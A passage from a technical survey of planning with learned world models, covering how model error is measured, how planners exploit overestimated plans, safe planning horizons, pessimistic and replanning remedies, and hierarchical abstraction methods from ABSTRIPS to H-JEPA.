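| All numbers equally, 20,000 moves | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| Extra weight on key pickups and door openings | 0.128 | 0.043 | 79% |
| Extra weight on relevant numbers | 0.111 | 0.020 | 35% |
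| Relevant numbers only | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |
| All numbers equally, 12,000 moves | 0.355 | 0.383 | 70% |

The network trained without the irrelevant numbers had the lowest error on both measures but almost never reached the goal. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to its simulated futures drifting away from the kind of data it was trained on. The theory of irrelevance covers removing variables from a correct model, so this result does not contradict it. A learned model can be accurate on recorded moves and still fail in the situations a planner simulates.

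Decision-relevant error is therefore a good measure when the errors are random noise, but it is unreliable for the learned models here. Using it also requires knowing which numbers are relevant. Adding only the fixed colour to the list of relevant numbers weakened the correlation for the 48 noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45. When the researchers tried to estimate relevance from exploratory data, about 40% of the weight went to irrelevant numbers, and the measure did no better than total error.

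### Judging models by the decisions they lead to

A more direct approach is to test the decisions made with the model. In their survey *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning researchers had already found that accurate one-step predictions often fail to produce good control, a problem called *objective mismatch*. They find that recent work on video-generating world models has largely gone back to measuring picture quality.

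In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model on video from 200 simulated tasks, then measured its picture quality and planning on ten new tasks. They scored the predicted video in decibels relative to a forecast that repeats the last frame, so a negative score is worse than predicting no change. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

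| Extra training on the new tasks | Predicted video (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Recordings of an agent doing nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Recordings of random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Recordings of people playing | +3.9 | 0.362 |

The model without extra training predicted far worse pictures than the next two models but led to better plans. Among the models with extra training, better pictures mostly went with better planning. A likely reason for the exception is that planning takes the agent towards the goal, and an agent that does nothing rarely gets near it. The scores come from only three attempts per task, so small differences mean little.

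Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found a similar mismatch in an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel. The study compared three trained versions, whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven, on a task where a dot must move between two rooms. When the goal was 25 frames ahead, the more accurate versions planned better. When it was 100 frames ahead, the least accurate version planned best by a wide margin, and the other two finished farther from the goal than random actions did. Because the study covers only three versions and one task, it shows only that the ranking can change with the distance to the goal.

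Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from an AI company, tests decisions without running a full planner. The world model gets a short history and five sequences of actions, one of them random, and predicts the total reward of each. The benchmark picks the sequence with the highest prediction and looks up what it really earned. The score is

(best reward − reward of the chosen sequence) / (best reward − reward of the random sequence).

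In one task, a robot arm has to press a button, and the five sequences earn 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. A model that leads to choosing the second-best sequence scores (620 − 272)/(620 − 33), or about 0.59, where 0 is perfect.

This test checks whether a model can rank five given plans. A planner that searches freely may consider thousands, including plans unlike anything in the model's training data. A model that passes the test could still fail in such a search.

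### Why a planner finds the errors

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value. That value can be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimates it, and the planner cannot distinguish the two cases. It therefore tends to pick plans that the model overestimates. *Model exploitation* occurs when the chosen plan has a higher predicted value than an alternative but a lower actual value.

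Suppose the delivery robot has one good route worth 8, and the model values it correctly. Every other route is worth 5. The model values 99% of those correctly, but for the remaining 1% it misses an obstacle and predicts 10. Its average error on a poor route is only 0.05. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the planner chooses a poor route depends on how many poor routes it examines.

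| Poor routes examined | Chance of choosing a poor route | Average predicted value | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.3 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 10.0 | 5.0 |

In this example, more search raises the predicted value and lowers the real value. The planner knows the best route from the start, so searching can't improve on it. Usually a search also finds better plans, at least at first, so the real value rises before it falls.

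A milder form of the effect occurs in computer chess. The essay *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* notes that when two strong programs play each other, both sometimes estimate that they are slightly ahead. Each program steers towards positions it rates highly, so the game tends to reach positions where their estimates differ.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the rise and fall in learned world models. Their main planner uses the *cross-entropy method*, which samples 300 random sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples 300 more that resemble those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Normally only the final plan is carried out, but they also carried out the plan from every earlier round.

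In the Wall task, an agent must go through a door between two rooms. The planner's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking. At round 30, the planner no longer solved 52% of the problems it had solved in some earlier round.

The cause was a fault in the training data. In the video frames, the agent moved two units per unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both rates, and its error on test data looked normal. The planner found plans with oversized actions that worked only under the wrong rate. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised the success rate to 82%.

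Not every planner had this problem. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven combinations failed on 14% to 68% of the problems they had previously solved, and the other six failed on at most 8%.

A simple safeguard is to forbid actions outside the range in the training data. On Wall, this reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. It made no difference in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, because nearly all the actions were already in range. There, the model mispredicted combinations of individually ordinary actions.

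*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang et al., 2026) studied a different kind of search, which improves a plan by many small adjustments. The experiments used H-JEPA in the maze with the four-legged robot. The first ten adjustments brought the robot closer to its target, both in the model and in the simulator. After that, the predicted error kept falling, but the error in the simulator stayed about the same.

The model also ranked sets of eight plans. The correlation between predicted and real results was 0.41 for plans taken from recorded behaviour and −0.03, no better than chance, for plans produced by the search. Plans from the search may also resemble each other more, which would make them harder to rank. Still, the model's ability to rank ordinary plans did not extend to those the search produced.

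Some failures that seem to come from the model are partly caused by the planner. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) calls a failure a *search error* if another planner with the same model, plan-scoring method and computing budget would avoid it. Otherwise it is a *model error*. By this definition, some failures on Wall are search errors, because the same search does better if it stops after 11 rounds.

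### Can an imperfect model be safe to search?

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, ask whether a model can be imperfect and still leave nothing to exploit. They define exploitation as a reversed ranking. A model and the world are *exploitable* for a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

value of π > value of π′ in the world, but value of π′ > value of π in the model.

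This definition does not require the planner to choose either policy. It asks only whether the model ranks some pair the wrong way round.

A model is *trivial* if every policy has the same value in it, and two models are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. Doubling every travel time in a model, for example, can produce an equivalent one. The main theorem states that two models are exploitable if neither is trivial, they are not equivalent, and the set of policies includes at least one policy together with all the policies that differ from it by sufficiently small changes in action probabilities.

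The idea behind the proof is geometric. Starting from any policy, we can change the action probabilities slightly in many directions. One direction raises the value fastest in the world, and one raises it fastest in the model. If these two directions differ, some small change raises the value in the world and lowers it in the model, so the policies before and after that change are a reversed pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that if the two directions agree at every policy, the world and the model rank all policies identically.

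The theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best, so restricting the planner to good policies does not help. It does not cover a finite list, such as the five sequences in Reka's test. A finite list may or may not contain a reversed pair, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no simple condition that determines whether it does.

The theorem applies to nearly every model anyone will build, but it proves only that a reversed pair of policies exists, and that pair may not matter. If two corridors differ by a tenth of a second, a robot that takes the slower one loses only that much time. Both policies may also be ones the planner would never choose, such as two slightly different ways of driving in circles.

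For this reason, the paper also defines a tolerant version. A model is exploitable beyond a tolerance ε only if the world prefers π by more than ε and the model prefers π′ by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, and a model whose transition probabilities are off by at most δ in total variation, this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

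Bhamidipaty and colleagues call H the *safe horizon* and derive it from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma. With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ, where δ is the model error. An error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model 100 times as accurate.

An example shows what happens at the limit. A robot receives a reward of 1 per step while a machine runs, and at every step it must press button A or button B. In reality, A is safe and B has a 1% chance of breaking the machine permanently. The model swaps the two buttons, so the planner always chooses B. With an effective horizon of 11, always pressing A is worth 11 and always pressing B is worth 10, so the planner loses 1, which is exactly the tolerance. With an effective horizon of 101, the same mistake loses 50.5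 out of 101.

The requirement looks less severe if the tolerance grows with the highest possible value. A loss of 1 is 9% of that value at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If we instead set the tolerance at 10% of the highest possible value, the same bound gives a safe horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which is about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and about 1,112 for an error of 0.0001. The safe horizon now grows roughly in inverse proportion to the error.

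The theorem is less useful for judging a particular learned model. Like the simulation lemma, it depends on the largest error over all states and actions, which is usually impossible to measure, and it treats a slightly wrong prediction as completely wrong. If each centimetre counts as a separate state and a model always places the robot one centimetre from where it will be, δ is 1. The safe horizon is then only 2 steps at a tolerance of 1, though the model may be excellent for planning a route across a room. Even within the safe horizon, the value loss can exceed ε. It can be almost 2ε if the worse policy scores very slightly higher in the model.

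### Planning less far ahead

Given the safe horizon, an obvious remedy is to plan over a shorter horizon than the task has. Bhamidipaty and colleagues credit Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis with showing in 2015 that a planner should use a shorter effective horizon when it has little data to learn its model from.

Experiments with learned models also show that looking farther ahead does not always help. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon of a trained system on four control tasks. The best horizon on each task was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's usual 6 steps, and planning took more than three times as long. In Wang and colleagues' gridworld, noise on the relevant numbers also did more damage when the planner searched deeper.

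Using a lower discount factor to guard against model error makes the planner undervalue later rewards. Suppose the real discount factor is 0.99 and the robot can earn either 5 after five steps or 20 after 40. The later reward is worth 13.4 and the earlier one 4.8. Even with a perfect model, a planner that uses 0.9 values the later reward at 0.3 and the earlier one at 3.0, so it takes the earlier one and loses 8.6.

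An agent can sometimes keep a long horizon and shorten only its simulations. Many systems learn a policy from simulated experience instead of planning at every step. Errors build up over a long simulation. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, about 63% of simulations have gone wrong after 100 steps, but only about 5% after five. In a 2019 paper, Michael Janner and others therefore start each simulation from a state the agent has visited and run it for only a few steps. An estimate of long-term value can account for the rewards that come after the simulation ends.

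The simulations then stay close to recorded experience. *SAFER* (2026), which is about planning for self-driving cars, groups this method with others that keep the agent where its model is reliable. With all of these methods, the agent gives up any improvement that lies beyond the situations its model covers.

### Penalising uncertain plans

A planner can also be pessimistic and lower the value of plans that its model has little data about. The usual way to detect such plans is to train several models on the same data and see where their predictions differ. The planner might then score each plan by the average prediction minus the gap between the highest and the lowest.

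| Route | Three models' predictions | Average | Gap | Score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Blocked | 5, 5, 17 | 9 | 12 | −3 | 5 |
| Untried shortcut | 9, 12, 15 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The penalty keeps the robot off the blocked route, which has a higher average than the familiar one, but it also keeps the robot off the shortcut, which is the best of the three. A smaller penalty would let the robot take the shortcut but would protect less against other mistakes.

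A stricter version, MOReL, changes the model so that any sufficiently uncertain step leads to a state the agent can never leave. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that this gives strong guarantees on how far the resulting policy can be from the best one.

Disagreement among models reveals a mistake only if they don't all make it. In the Wall task, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors. This raised the success rate from 39% to 61%, still below the 82% achieved with corrected data. Models trained on the same faulty data may agree on the wrong answer.

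One remedy, the *round-trip check*, tests for a contradiction within a single prediction. A small network takes two successive predicted states and infers how far the agent must have moved. If that distance doesn't match the actions in the plan, the planner adds a penalty. On Wall, this raised success to 76% and added only 0.2% to the planning time. But in several tasks where the planner had rarely exploited the model, success was lower with the check.

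Instead of searching, Liu and colleagues train a network on recorded behaviour to propose plans for reaching a given target, and use the world model only to choose among them. With 100 proposals and no further adjustment, the chosen plans ended closer to the target than those found by any length of search the team tried. But a network that imitates recorded behaviour is unlikely to propose a plan very different from anything in the recordings.

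### Replanning, and when it cannot help

Replanning every step or every few steps stops prediction errors from building up over the whole task, because each new plan starts from where the agent really is. *HaM-World*'s planner replans at every step, so it needs only a good enough next action rather than an accurate prediction 20 steps ahead.

In Tian and colleagues' tests on Wall, the first plan solved 54% of the problems when each search stopped after ten rounds. Success rose to 88% when the agent made a second plan from where the first one ended. Replanning helped less with the robot arm and the cube, raising success only from 64% to 70%. Adding the round-trip check raised it to 81%, so replanning had not stopped the search from exploiting model errors.

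Replanning takes more computation, since the agent has to search repeatedly while it acts. It also works only if the agent can still recover after a mistake. In the task with two possible goals, Wang and colleagues' planner still walked into the hazard in 35 of 240 attempts when its model had noise on the colour. It replanned at every step, but the new plan would have come after it had already entered the hazard.

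Replanning is also limited because a new plan from the same model can contain the same mistake. The agent whose model had never learned what picking up the key does could replan 60 times in one attempt, but it wandered around the first room every time. Nothing irreversible had happened, and the key was available throughout.

In such cases the model has to change, which takes new data about what it gets wrong. Hansen and Wang used their model to choose this data. They simulated possible courses of action and carried out the ones where a built-in warning signal suggested that the model's predictions were least reliable. With 50 recordings per task, this raised the planning score from 0.276 to 0.325. The same number of recordings from experts gave a score of 0.362.

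This is the opposite of pessimism, because it sends the agent to the situations that a cautious planner avoids. In a simulator, this takes only computing time, but a real car cannot learn about collisions this way. *SAFER* therefore stages the failures offline, has an expert annotate them, and then updates the model on the states that its planner reaches.

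## Using the three assumptions together, at several levels of detail

A planner does not need the same level of detail everywhere. The delivery robot can model the next few doors one by one and treat the far end of the building as a few large areas, each either clear or blocked, since it can fill in the details when it gets closer. Researchers have built planners that mix levels of detail since the 1970s. Early ones made a rough plan of the whole task and then filled it in, and some later ones change which parts are modeled in detail as the agent moves.

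### Rough plans first

In 1974, Earl Sacerdoti published ABSTRIPS, a planner based on STRIPS, which lists the preconditions that must be true before each action. ABSTRIPS gives each precondition a number for how critical it is. It first solves the problem using only the most critical preconditions, then restores the others one level at a time and inserts the extra actions they require.

For example, the robot's rough plan might be "fetch the parcel, go to the lab, put the parcel down", with doors left out. At the next level, going to the lab requires an open door, so the planner inserts "open the lab door". The planner searches only for short sequences that fill the gaps between steps it has already chosen, rather than for the whole plan at once.

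Suppose a task takes 27 actions, with four to choose from at each step. A direct search may have to try 4²⁷ sequences, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. Suppose instead that the planner finds a rough plan of three steps, expands each step into three, and then expands each of those into three to reach 27. It solves 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 small problems with 4³ = 64 sequences each, for a total of 832 sequences. If the small problems stay this short, the work grows in proportion to the length of the plan instead of exponentially. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves that a hierarchy can achieve this under certain assumptions.

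The most important assumption is that, if the problem has a solution, the planner can turn every abstract plan into a full one by filling in details. Bacchus and Yang call this the *downward refinement property* in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, and they note that real problems often lack it. The gaps in an abstract plan must also be easy to fill, and filling one must not interfere with the others.

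Suppose the rough plan takes the robot along the north corridor, which is shorter than the south one but has a flight of stairs that the rough model leaves out. No inserted action will get a wheeled robot up the stairs, so the planner has to discard the details it has filled in, go back to the rough plan and try the south corridor. If ten routes look equally good in the rough model and only one avoids stairs, the planner fills in the details of an average of 4.5 unworkable plans before it finds the right one.

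In experiments with ABSTRIPS and a later planner, AbTweak, abstraction made the search more efficient only when most abstract plans could be refined, and it sometimes slowed the search when they could not. Bacchus and Yang also calculated how much search to expect for any given probability that a plan can be refined. The search is short when this probability is close to 1. It is also short when the probability is close to 0, presumably because bad plans fail before the planner has done much work on them. At probabilities in between, the planner can fill in several levels of a plan before reaching one where the plan cannot be refined.

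The downward refinement property doesn't guarantee a saving either. In *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, Bäckström and Jonsson (1995) constructed a problem equivalent to a row of paired switches, all off at the start. The agent can change one switch in each pair only while both switches in the previous pair are off, and the other only while both are on. It can change the switches in the first pair at any time, and the goal is to turn on both switches in the last pair.

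With n switches, n actions are enough. In each pair, the agent first turns on the switch that needs the previous pair off, then turns the previous pair on, then turns on the remaining switch. Some abstraction hierarchies impose the opposite order, so the agent has to turn the previous pair on, change one switch, turn the previous pair off again and change the other. The work doubles with every pair, and the plan takes 2^(n/2+1) − 2 actions. For 40 switches, that is 2,097,150 actions instead of 40.

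Every abstract plan in this problem can be refined, so a program that checks only whether plans can be refined cannot distinguish the good hierarchy from the bad one. Bäckström and Jonsson show that two programs for generating hierarchies can produce the bad one. A conventional planner with a simple search rule solves the same problem quickly without a hierarchy.

### Planning over the likely states

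*Envelope methods*, which Thomas Dean, Leslie Kaelbling, Jak Kirman and Ann Nicholson described in 1995, leave out states, whereas ABSTRIPS leaves out preconditions. The planner first does a quick search for any path to the goal. The states on that path form the *envelope*, and the planner finds the best policy for this small set, treating everything outside it as a single state. It then adds states that the agent might stray into and plans again. Meanwhile, the agent can act on the latest policy.

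If the robot's path has 40 positions, the first envelope has 40 states. If the robot sometimes drifts into a side room, the planner adds that room to the envelope and works out how the robot can get back. The planner may never add the other side of the building.

An envelope works badly if the initial path is poor. It can also leave out rare disasters. Baum, Nicholson and Dix (2012), in *Proximity-Based Non-uniform Abstractions for Approximate Planning*, point out that Dean and colleagues' algorithm tended to mark inescapable states near the path for removal, because the current policy seldom reached them. The algorithm needed a special rule to keep these states, since without them the planner could later choose a new path that leads into one.

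### Detail that moves with the agent

Baum and colleagues' own planner covers the whole world but ignores different variables in different places. In one of their test problems, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid with three closed doors. The agent's position, the state of each door and whether the agent has been damaged together give 1,600 possible states. The planner starts by modelling each door only on the squares next to it, which reduces the number of states to 212.

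To decide where to add detail, the planner computes the *proximity* of each state. This is the probability of finding the agent there at a randomly chosen moment in the near future:

P(s) = (1−γₚ) × [1 if s is the current state, otherwise 0] + γₚ Σ P(s′) × (chance of moving from s′ to s).

The sum runs over all states s′. Baum and colleagues set γₚ to 0.95, so the random moment is about 20 steps away on average. They also assume a 10% chance at each step that the agent will depart from its current policy, since the policy may change. The planner adds variables where proximity is high and can remove them where it is low, so the model stays detailed near the agent as the agent moves.

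This method relies on all three assumptions. It represents distant places in less detail, leaves out doors where they seem irrelevant, and assumes each omitted door has a 50% chance of being open.

Mixing levels of detail also created a new kind of error. Each attempt to open a door in the grid succeeds only 10% of the time. But if the agent steps away from a closed door to a square where the model ignores the door, and then returns, the model assigns a 50% chance that the door is open. The planner therefore has the agent walk back and forth forever instead of trying to open the door. Baum and colleagues call this the *ostrich effect*. The planner predicted a value of −19.0, better than the −27.5 of the best possible plan. The real value was −100,000, because the agent never reached the goal.

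The 50% is a reasonable guess about an unknown door, but the model redraws the door's state at random on every visit, while the real door stays closed. To fix this, the planner compares actions at a single level of detail, ignoring any variable that is missing from at least one possible next state, so the agent cannot gain by forgetting. The detailed region must then extend at least one step beyond where the detail matters.

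A second error appears when the planner adds a variable. The new states start with the value of the state they replace, which is too high for some of them. The planner may change its route to reach these overvalued states, add detail along the new route and cause the same error there. Updating the values for two rounds before changing the policy was enough to prevent this.

### How well moving detail works

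One of Baum and colleagues' methods adds a door variable around the door for as long as it changes the best action. In the grid with three doors, this method alone found the best plan in all ten runs with about 14% of the states.

The planner failed every time when the doors were locked and the keys were elsewhere on the grid. The model leaves out the door when the agent is near a key, so the agent has no reason to pick the key up, and it leaves out the key when the agent is near the door, so the door can't be unlocked. With proximity added, the planner solved the three-key problem in seven runs out of ten, but its model had 46% as many states as the full model. The agent did better when it could act while still planning, reaching the goal in over 90% of runs.

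The savings were far larger in a ring of rooms where the agent needs the light on to move. With 25 rooms, there are 839 million states. The agent reached the last room in almost half the runs, in one case with a model of only about 2,000 states. In runs where the model kept growing, the planner became too slow and the agent never reached the last room.

On a manufacturing problem that other planners had handled, the agent earned no reward in any run. The standard starting model was too large for the planner, and the alternative, which merged the whole world into one state, gave the planner no information about where to add detail. In a problem about a car with a limited supply of spare tyres, the planner reached the goal in some runs after the researchers hand-picked a starting model that included the places along the route. This method, like envelope methods, therefore needs a rough idea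 of the solution before it starts.

### Nearly decomposable systems

Mixed levels of detail are useful only if a brief summary of the distant parts of the world is good enough. In 1961, Herbert Simon and Albert Ando described a class of systems where it is, which Simon called *nearly decomposable*. His example was a building where thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, so heat spreads quickly within a room and slowly between rooms.

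In the linear version, a list x of all the temperatures changes by the rule

x(t+1) = (A + εB) x(t).

The matrix A contains the strong links within each room, B contains the links between rooms, and ε is a small number. At first εB has little effect, so each room behaves almost as if it were alone. Later, once the temperatures within each room have evened out, one number per room is enough to predict how the rooms affect each other.

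Suppose there are two rooms, the difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every minute, and the difference between the rooms' average temperatures shrinks by 1% per minute. This would justify all three assumptions:

- **Locality.** If one room is 10 degrees warmer than the other on average, each room's average moves by only about a quarter of a degree in the first five minutes. A plan for the next five minutes can leave the other room out.
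- **Irrelevance.** If two cubicles differ by 8 degrees, the difference falls below a hundredth of a degree in ten minutes. A plan for the next hour in the other room can ignore which cubicle was warmer.
- **Favourable approximation.** A model with one temperature per room is slightly wrong, but the error stays small as long as heat spreads much faster within rooms than between them.

The time scale determines which simplification to use. Over five minutes, the other room does not matter. Over an hour, its average matters, but the individual cubicles do not. This is a good reason to model the near future in local detail and the distant future in summaries.

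Treating the link between two rooms as weak works only while the link stays as it is. If the robot props open the door between them, the temperatures even out much faster, and the robot's own action has made the model wrong. Some details also never average out as temperatures do. If the robot needs a key that is in a distant drawer, a summary such as "the room contains 40 objects" is no use to it, because it omits where the key is.

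### What information survives over a distance

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has made the more general claim that information about most of a system's details disappears with distance, so only a small summary of the system is relevant far away. A standard example is a gas in a sealed, insulated container. After enough collisions, a measurement reveals almost nothing about where each molecule started, but it still reveals the total energy, because collisions conserve it.

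In 2021, Wentworth gave a mathematical argument for part of this, the *telephone theorem*, named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Each player hears only the previous one, so information about the original message can never increase along the line. It also cannot fall below zero, so it must level off, and players far enough along pass on whatever information remains with practically no further loss.

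The theorem describes only what happens in the limit, which is a weakness for planning. Suppose each player passes on a yes-or-no message with a 1% chance of error. After 200 players, the last one is right 51% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. But after ten players, the last one is still right 91% of the time, and a robot's plans may well depend on things ten links away. Unlike the exponential decay property, the theorem gives no general rate at which details disappear.

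The theorem also does not show that the surviving summary is small. If every player checks and corrects the message, as computers do when they pass on an email, a message as long as a book can arrive without losing a letter. Whether most of the world resembles the gas or the email is an empirical question. A 2023 review by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that Wentworth's theorems did not yet support the broader claims and that there were few experiments.

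The claim is plausible for temperature, traffic and crowds, but much less plausible for anything people deliberately record or transmit. Where it holds, a planner still has to find the right summary, which recent systems try to learn from data.

### Planners that learn their levels

H-JEPA has several levels, and each higher level predicts further ahead, using its own representation. The top level plans a coarse route to the goal. The first state on this route becomes the target for the level below, and so on down to the level that produces movements. The system carries out a few actions, looks again and makes a new plan, so it never works out the later parts of the route in detail ahead of time.

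In the maze with the four-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues found that planning with three levels succeeded far more often than planning with one, and took less computation. To find out why, they let a single-level planner measure its distance from the goal in a higher level's representation. With the two-level model, this planner succeeded 31% of the time, not far below the full two-level planner's 39%. With the three-level model, it succeeded at most 22% of the time, compared with 73% for the full planner, so most of the three-level planner's gain came from planning through intermediate targets.

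Adding a fourth level reduced success to 63%. When the task was to push a T-shaped block, even three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to train a level that predicts so far ahead. The higher levels dropped detail only where the fastest-changing features varied at least twice as quickly as the slowest, which fits Simon and Ando's account of when summaries work.

Each higher level of H-JEPA covers twice as many time steps as the one below. A fixed ratio is awkward for tasks whose stages vary in length. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2026) therefore introduces LMTA, a planner that searches over subgoals of different lengths. For each subgoal, its model predicts the resulting state and total reward in a single step, however many actions the subgoal takes. After choosing a subgoal, LMTA decides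 how much of a limited budget to allocate to it, and a separate policy picks the individual actions.

They tested it on networks of 500 nodes. One task was to choose people who would spread a message through a social network, and the other was to plan rewarding routes over several days.

| Method, with a budget of 70 | Spreading a message | Planning routes |
|---|---|---|
| LMTA | 324 | 31.6 |
| LMTA without planning over subgoals | 307 | 15.9 |
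| Single-level learning without planning | 243 | 15.9 |
| Best simple rule tested | 314 | 23.6 |

Looking ahead over subgoals doubled the reward in the routing task but raised it by only about 5% in the message-spreading task, where a simple rule did nearly as well. LMTA also got more reward than a version of MuZero that searched over individual actions.

Both systems use learned representations that people cannot easily read. In *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a robot instead learns facts such as "the jug is full" and rules for how they change. The rules cover both the robot's actions and processes that run without it, such as water heating in a kettle. The planner skips from one change in the facts to the next, so it can plan to switch on the kettle, do something else and come back, without simulating the temperature in between.

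After one or two demonstrations and at most three rounds of practice, the robot solved nearly all of the new tasks in three simulated settings and over 80% in the other two. The new tasks had more objects and harder goals than those it had practised on. Timing was essential, since a hand-written version with the same delay for every process solved almost nothing. Liang and colleagues did not compare the system with a planner that simulates every frame, so their results do not measure how much the skipping itself helped.

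The learned rules were also incomplete. When filling jugs, the robot learned that water spills if there is no jug under the tap, but not that it spills if the jug is already full. A planner that skips ahead cannot account for the rising water if none of its rules include it.

### A fixed budget for the delivery robot

Suppose the robot's computer can handle 10,240 states. The building's 100 rooms lie in a row, with 99 doors between them. A model of R rooms with v yes-or-no variables has R × 2ᵛ states, so once a model reaches the limit, doubling the number of rooms means removing one variable.

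A longer trip also makes more variables relevant. On a trip of 20 rooms, the battery may run low. On a trip of 40, it also matters whether the charger is free, and on a trip of 100, whether the lab will still be open when the robot arrives. The robot uses its remaining variables to track doors and assumes that all other doors are open, although each of those is closed 1% of the time, independently of the rest.

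| Rooms in the plan | Variables available | Needed for other things | Doors tracked | Doors assumed open | Chance that at least one of these is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | all 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 9 | 1 | 8 of 19 | 11 | 10% |
| 40 | 8 | 2 | 6 of 39 | 33 | 28% |
| 100 | 6 | 3 | 3 of 99 | 96 | 62% |

The longer horizon weakens all three assumptions. More rooms are close enough to matter, fewer details are irrelevant, and an approximation that was wrong once in 100 doors now has 96 chances to be wrong. Discounting does not remove the problem. By the locality bound, an effective horizon of 100 steps requires a model that reaches about ten times as far as a horizon of 10 steps does, for the same relative error.

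The robot can use the same budget better by planning at two levels of detail. Half of the budget goes to a detailed model of the next ten rooms and the nine doors between them, which has 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 states. The other half goes to a coarse model that divides the building into ten blocks of ten rooms. Its nine binary variables are the battery, the charger, the lab, and whether each of the next six blocks is clear or blocked, so it also has 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 states.

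The robot now assumes only that the last three blocks are clear. They contain 30 doors, counting the ones that lead into each block, so the assumption is wrong 26% of the time instead of 62%. The robot will also have replanned several times before it reaches them.

The coarse model can still mislead the robot. Suppose the fifth block has a locked door, and the badge that opens it is in the second room. The coarse model shows the fifth block as blocked, and the detailed model contains no door that the badge would open, so the robot walks past the badge. Adding a variable for the badge to both models would solve this, but it would double the size of each. To make room, the robot would have to stop tracking one nearby door and one distant block.
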